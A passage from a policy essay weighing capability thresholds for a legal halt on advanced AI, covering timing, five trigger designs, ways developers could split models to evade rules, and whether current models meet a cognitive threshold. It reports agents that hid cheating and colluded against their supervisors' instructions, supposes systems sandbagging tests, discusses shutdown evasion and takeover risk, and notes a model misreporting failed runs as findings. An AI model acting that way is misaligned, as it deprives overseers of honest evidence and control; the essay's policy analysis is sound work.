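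Some of the worst harms may come before robots can match people at physical tasks, because the work that leads to those harms happens on computers. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. The attacks weren't irreversible, but they required no physical skill.

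AI research is the more serious case. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. They therefore want to halt development before any system can automate AI research. For them, as for the forecasters who would start pacing at the Automated Coder milestone, even a trigger based only on cognitive work could come too late.

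The median Metaculus forecast for the time between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the all-task date in the example. Adding medians from separate questions is crude, and the range for this one runs from about 8 months to almost 10 years. At the short end, superintelligence would arrive in May 2028, before even the cognitive-only halt took effect.

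The 38-month gap might also close faster than expected. If robots lag because data is scarce and control software is weak, AI systems that are very good at research could fix much of that. People counting on several more years would then have only a few months.

Finally, people can reverse a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but not extinction. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't establish how early, since taken alone it would have justified stopping AI research in 1970.

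### The case against it

A halt has drawbacks from the day it starts. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI, so the loss would be the added benefits of better systems. They concede that their agreement would give up beneficial abilities and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. People would also die because of a 38-month delay to a medicine that AI would have helped to find.

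Opponents can also argue that people would have time to respond because physical production is slow. Suppose irreversible harm requires AI systems to run an industrial base without human workers. Robots would first have to become skilled, which is roughly when an all-task threshold would be met, and manufacturers would then have to build millions of them. If output doubled every six months, going from 100,000 robots to ten million would take 3.3 years. Counting from November 2030, that would be early 2034, more than two years after the all-task halt took effect. Anyone could also see the factories being built. For this kind of harm, the all-task trigger would be early enough.

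The argument depends heavily on whether AI systems could do irreversible harm while people still did most of the physical work. Karnofsky thinks hundreds of millions of remote workers could do such harm, and Lee doubts they could unless they were given control of weapons and infrastructure.

A premature halt could also make a later one harder. If voters and allies will tolerate a halt for only three years, one that starts in September 2028 ends in September 2031. If the danger arrived in 2033, governments would have used up their political support on years when little was going to happen, and companies could cite the first halt as a false alarm.

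Forecasters on Metaculus give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI arrives. That number deserves little weight, because only 168 people contributed and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. It also excludes an AI takeover that people survive.

A rough inequality shows how these considerations trade off. Let x be the chance that irreversible harm would fall within the 38-month window and y the chance that an early halt would prevent it. Let L be the loss from that harm, and K the cost of starting the halt 38 months sooner. The cognitive-only trigger is the better choice if

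x × y × L > K.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that halting early would prevent the harm half the time. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as halting early, a halt is justified when the chance of harm exceeds 2%. If it would be only 10 times as bad, the chance must exceed 20%. Someone who counts extinction as the loss of all future generations will consider the harm so large that almost any chance of it justifies halting early. Someone who thinks people would recover from anything AI could do while it dominates only cognitive work will see no reason to halt early. Most of the public disagreement seems to be about how likely the harm is, but how bad it would be probably matters as much.

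### Five designs for a trigger

Regulators could also combine a cognitive threshold with one for self-sufficiency, base the trigger on a system's ability to disempower humanity, or test what a system can get done with money.

| Design | What an inspector could measure | What an inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-only | Results against human experts on desk work, long projects and conversations | Capable robots run by an intellectually modest system |
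| All-task | The same, plus physical jobs done with robots the tester supplies | Harm that needs no robots, for as long as robots lag |
| Separate triggers for cognitive dominance and self-sufficiency | Desk-work results, and how many workers the AI supply chain still needs | A self-sufficient system that relies on hidden or coerced helpers |
| Power to disempower humanity | Only components, such as hacking or evading shutdown | How the components would work together |
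| Budget for hired people and commercial robots | Physical jobs completed, compared with human managers who have the same budget | Harm that needs no physical work, and jobs that workers would refuse |

A cognitive-only threshold is the easiest to test, since software can give a system thousands of desk tasks and people can grade the results, but its definition still matters. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, argues that there is no single "human level" because people differ so much in ability at any kind of cognitive work. Aguirre's "full" AGI has to perform essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and also learn new skills, which no single person could do. It would match people at any job they do mainly by computer or phone, so a test would need to include negotiations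 and difficult phone calls, which GDPval leaves out.

An inspector worried mainly about runaway AI research could use a much shorter list. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. A trigger might require a rating of 4 or more on most of these tasks. But the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, so a regulator would have to replace them with tests before enforcing the trigger with prison sentences.

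A threshold that covers all tasks would require physical tests, which are slow. Figure ran 420 trials to measure three household chores, or 140 per chore. At that rate, a list of 100 physical jobs would take 14,000 trials, and many of those jobs would be harder to stage than folding a towel. The tester would also have to choose the robot, and the same system could pass with one robot's hands and fail with another's.

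**Separate triggers.** Cotra proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a milestone for forecasters, so using it as a legal trigger would extend her idea. If it triggered the same halt as cognitive dominance, it would matter only if a system met it first, which seems unlikely. It would be more useful if it triggered a different restriction. For instance, cognitive dominance might trigger a halt to training more capable models, while signs of approaching self-sufficiency might trigger a ban on companies removing the last human workers from power stations and chip factories.

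An inspector could count those workers, or ask a factory to run for a month without them. But in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she expects an ambiguous period when people still do a few jobs and nobody knows how replaceable they are. A misaligned system might also get people to build what it needs in secret. She warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures, which is a good reason not to make self-sufficiency the only trigger.

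A threshold based on the power to disempower humanity would cover a system that is brilliant at a few harmful things and mediocre at everything else. The threshold's main weakness is that no one can safely run the whole test. Cotra considered a similar milestone, that AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, and found it much more confusing because people disagree about what a takeover is. A system's power also depends on how many copies are running and what they can access. A hundred million copies with bank accounts would have far more power than a thousand copies of the same software on a company's servers.

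Inspectors could instead test for individual abilities. Sanders and Casar's agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. If a system showed enough of these, officials could infer that it was dangerous, although they would be guessing about how the abilities would combine.

One possible test worth examining would give a system money, access to job boards and commercial robots, and a list of physical jobs it hadn't seen before. It might have a month to get a bookcase assembled, a fence repaired and a chemical sample analyzed. Inspectors would record how many jobs met the standard, what they cost, and how often someone had to step in when the system failed. Neither the Sanders–Casar bill nor the draft treaties include such a test.

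The system has to be compared with human managers who have the same budget. Otherwise any system that can hire a good plumber would count as outperforming most people at plumbing. A tester would need about 385 jobs for each manager to distinguish one who completes 60% of jobs from one who completes 50%, assuming the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At $500 a job, the test would cost a little over $190,000 for the system and the same for the human managers, which a government could easily afford.

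*AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy* (Linford, 2026) provides some evidence of how systems would do on the budget test. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 chose a gene therapy from 19 candidates, calculated where in an epileptic mouse's brain to inject it, and carried out the injection. It then stopped because of an equipment error. However, the researchers had provided a suitable machine, which the budget test would require a system to find for itself.

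*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a trial closer to management. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the trial before finding out whether the system could run the business, partly because he worried that it would sell customers a poor product.

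A budget test would correct the biggest weakness of an all-task threshold, which ignores what a system could get done through people. A system would probably pass the budget test much sooner than it would meet an all-task threshold, because most of the skills involved are cognitive. But the result would also depend on the market. If better robots went on sale, the same software might pass a test it had failed a year earlier. That would make the rule less predictable for developers, but it would reflect a real change in what the software could do. The test would measure very little of a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it couldn't include the tasks that worry people most, since no regulator would pay an AI system to try to build a weapon.

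### How developers could game the rules

Under an all-task rule, a developer could keep a system that was superhuman at all cognitive work below the threshold by never training it to control a robot. The developer could add that skill later, when it chose, or leave a customer to add it.

Sanders and Casar's early summary also covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities, and that phrase could help an all-task rule. Those abilities are cognitive, so the rule's drafter would have to extend the phrase to physical performance. The summary also includes penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the ban, but prosecutors would have trouble proving that a company left robots out of its training for that reason, because most AI companies have ordinary reasons for doing so.

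How many systems the phrase would cover depends on how "easily" is interpreted. In the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence's robot model learned most chores from less than nine hours of examples each, but an ordinary vision-language model never completed one. An inspector could therefore say that a robot model lacking one skill was easy to modify. But a developer would present a language model that had never controlled a robot arm, and the inspector could hardly say the same of that.

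A rule could define "easily" by cost. Testers might get, say, 1% of the system's original training budget to teach it physical skills, and would count whatever it could do afterward. This would only partly close the gap, because the examples needed to teach a robot may cost more than the computing power, and companies such as Figure own most of the recordings.

Companies could also get around the rule by dividing the work. One could sell a planner and another a robot controller, with neither product crossing the threshold alone. Physical Intelligence already offers its models over the internet, so a customer could connect the two products without training anything. Regulators would have to test the many combinations that people can easily assemble.

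A company could also evade a threshold for cognitive tasks by splitting skills across several models. Suppose a rule lists 90 domains and sets its threshold at superhuman performance in more than half of them. A company could train three models, each superhuman in a different 30 domains. Each model would be legal, but a simple program that sends each question to the right model would give customers a system that is superhuman in all 90.

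A cognitive-only rule would also allow a system with strong physical abilities but modest intellectual ones. Software that could run a large fleet of drones and construction robots, follow orders reliably and repair its own machines would fall far short of the threshold if it were no better than an average adult at law, mathematics or science. It could still be extremely dangerous if a malicious person gave the orders, because that person would no longer need soldiers or workers who might refuse. Robots are improving more slowly than language models, so such a system may never arrive before one that dominates cognitive work, but a separate limit on autonomous weapons would deal with the worst version of it fairly easily.

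The AI system itself might also try to mislead the testers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Such a system could also deliberately underperform on a test it expected to trigger a halt. This would be a problem for every design, since all require the system to show what it can do.

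### Has a system already met the cognitive-only threshold?

Some people think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already here. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said so when the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. A regulator with a rule that covered only cognitive work would have to decide whether they were right.

The best evidence in favor comes from mathematics in autumn 2026. Besides the quantum computing conjecture, AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Human experts had worked on the problem for decades without solving it. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked proof in November.

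That shows a very large margin in one domain, but a generality threshold also requires breadth. The same model can be uneven even among technical subjects. Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarizes the October results for six models on 11 tasks as "not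 yet". Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65% on average.

In November Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, so it was among the best models in the world when it fell short of the employee standard.

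A model can score 82% and still fail completely, because one bad mistake is enough to make a report unusable. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in 14% of attempts. If it met each one 97% of the time, it would meet all ten in 74% of attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, but the arithmetic suggests that models could go from failing nearly all of these tasks to passing most of them fairly quickly.

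The mistakes show poor judgment more than a lack of knowledge. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still drew a cluttered chart. In the November research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

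The test probably understates what AI can do in an office. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks are, by design, ones that AI fails. They also all come from a single research organization with exacting standards. But a regulator who wanted to know whether AI could replace a whole professional would learn more from these tasks than from self-contained ones.

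Mollick reached a similar verdict by asking whether Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer. He explicitly left out physical work and dealing with other people. His answer was "almost", and he calls the result "Jagged AGI". In one trial, the model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months, but the first version was joyless. The model didn't correct this on its own, though it fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick complained.

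The answer depends on the threshold's wording. AI clearly hasn't met the Future of Life Institute's description, "essentially all cognitive tasks", since the best model in July completed only 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's test. Nor has it met Aguirre's definition of full AGI. A threshold of "most cognitive tasks" is much closer. Today's models have quite likely met it for short, well-specified tasks like those in GDPval when compared with ordinary professionals, though not with the best ones. They haven't met it for open-ended tasks.

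In the timing condition, A is more a period of argument than a single date, and that period may already have begun. A government that waited for everyone to agree would in effect add the length of that period to E.

### Making the harm smaller or later

Instead of halting, people could try to satisfy the timing condition by moving H. A policy of resilience would do roughly that, although its supporters don't put it in those terms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a nonprofit research lab, STABL, to work on resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against the risks of AI. They want resilience to become central, alongside reform of the institutions that organize knowledge, work and government.

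Their starting point is close to that of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate species. In November the three authors said they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society at a pace set mostly by how fast people and organizations change. They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, as well as some of the industry's strongest opponents, who they think share that belief and so concentrate on slowing AI down.

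This fairly describes some people who want a halt, but not all of them. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of overcoming every obstacle can take institutions seriously and still want to stop before finding out. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they object to making it the goal to preserve the status quo.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Even if AI finds drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and safety risks. The researchers would ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make trials faster without making them more dangerous. Looking for ways to shorten delays can also help prevent harm. In the Firefox test, GLM 5.3 exploited the time between when a security patch was written and when it reached people's computers. If browser makers delivered patches within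 hours, that attack would mostly stop working, whoever had the model.

A halt can't recall software that people have already downloaded. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model with downloadable weights performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If a halt comes after a dangerous hacking ability appears in a closed model, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities, and possibly less if the halt doesn't cover the companies that release downloadable models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on making every model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands.

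They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, and they doubt that the usual tests are good guides. Most of these tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and the authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those and on open-ended work. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. A government could use repeated tests of this kind as an early warning for a halt, though the authors propose them for a different purpose.

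Resilience has serious limits as a substitute for a halt. It works best against harms that people can survive and repair, such as cyberattacks, fraud and sudden unemployment. It helps much less against a system that permanently takes control, because people can't recover unless they still run the hospitals, courts and power stations they need. Reforming those institutions could easily take longer than the 38 months between the two triggers in the example. But much of the work is useful even if superintelligence never arrives, so governments can begin it before they agree on which tasks should count toward a threshold.
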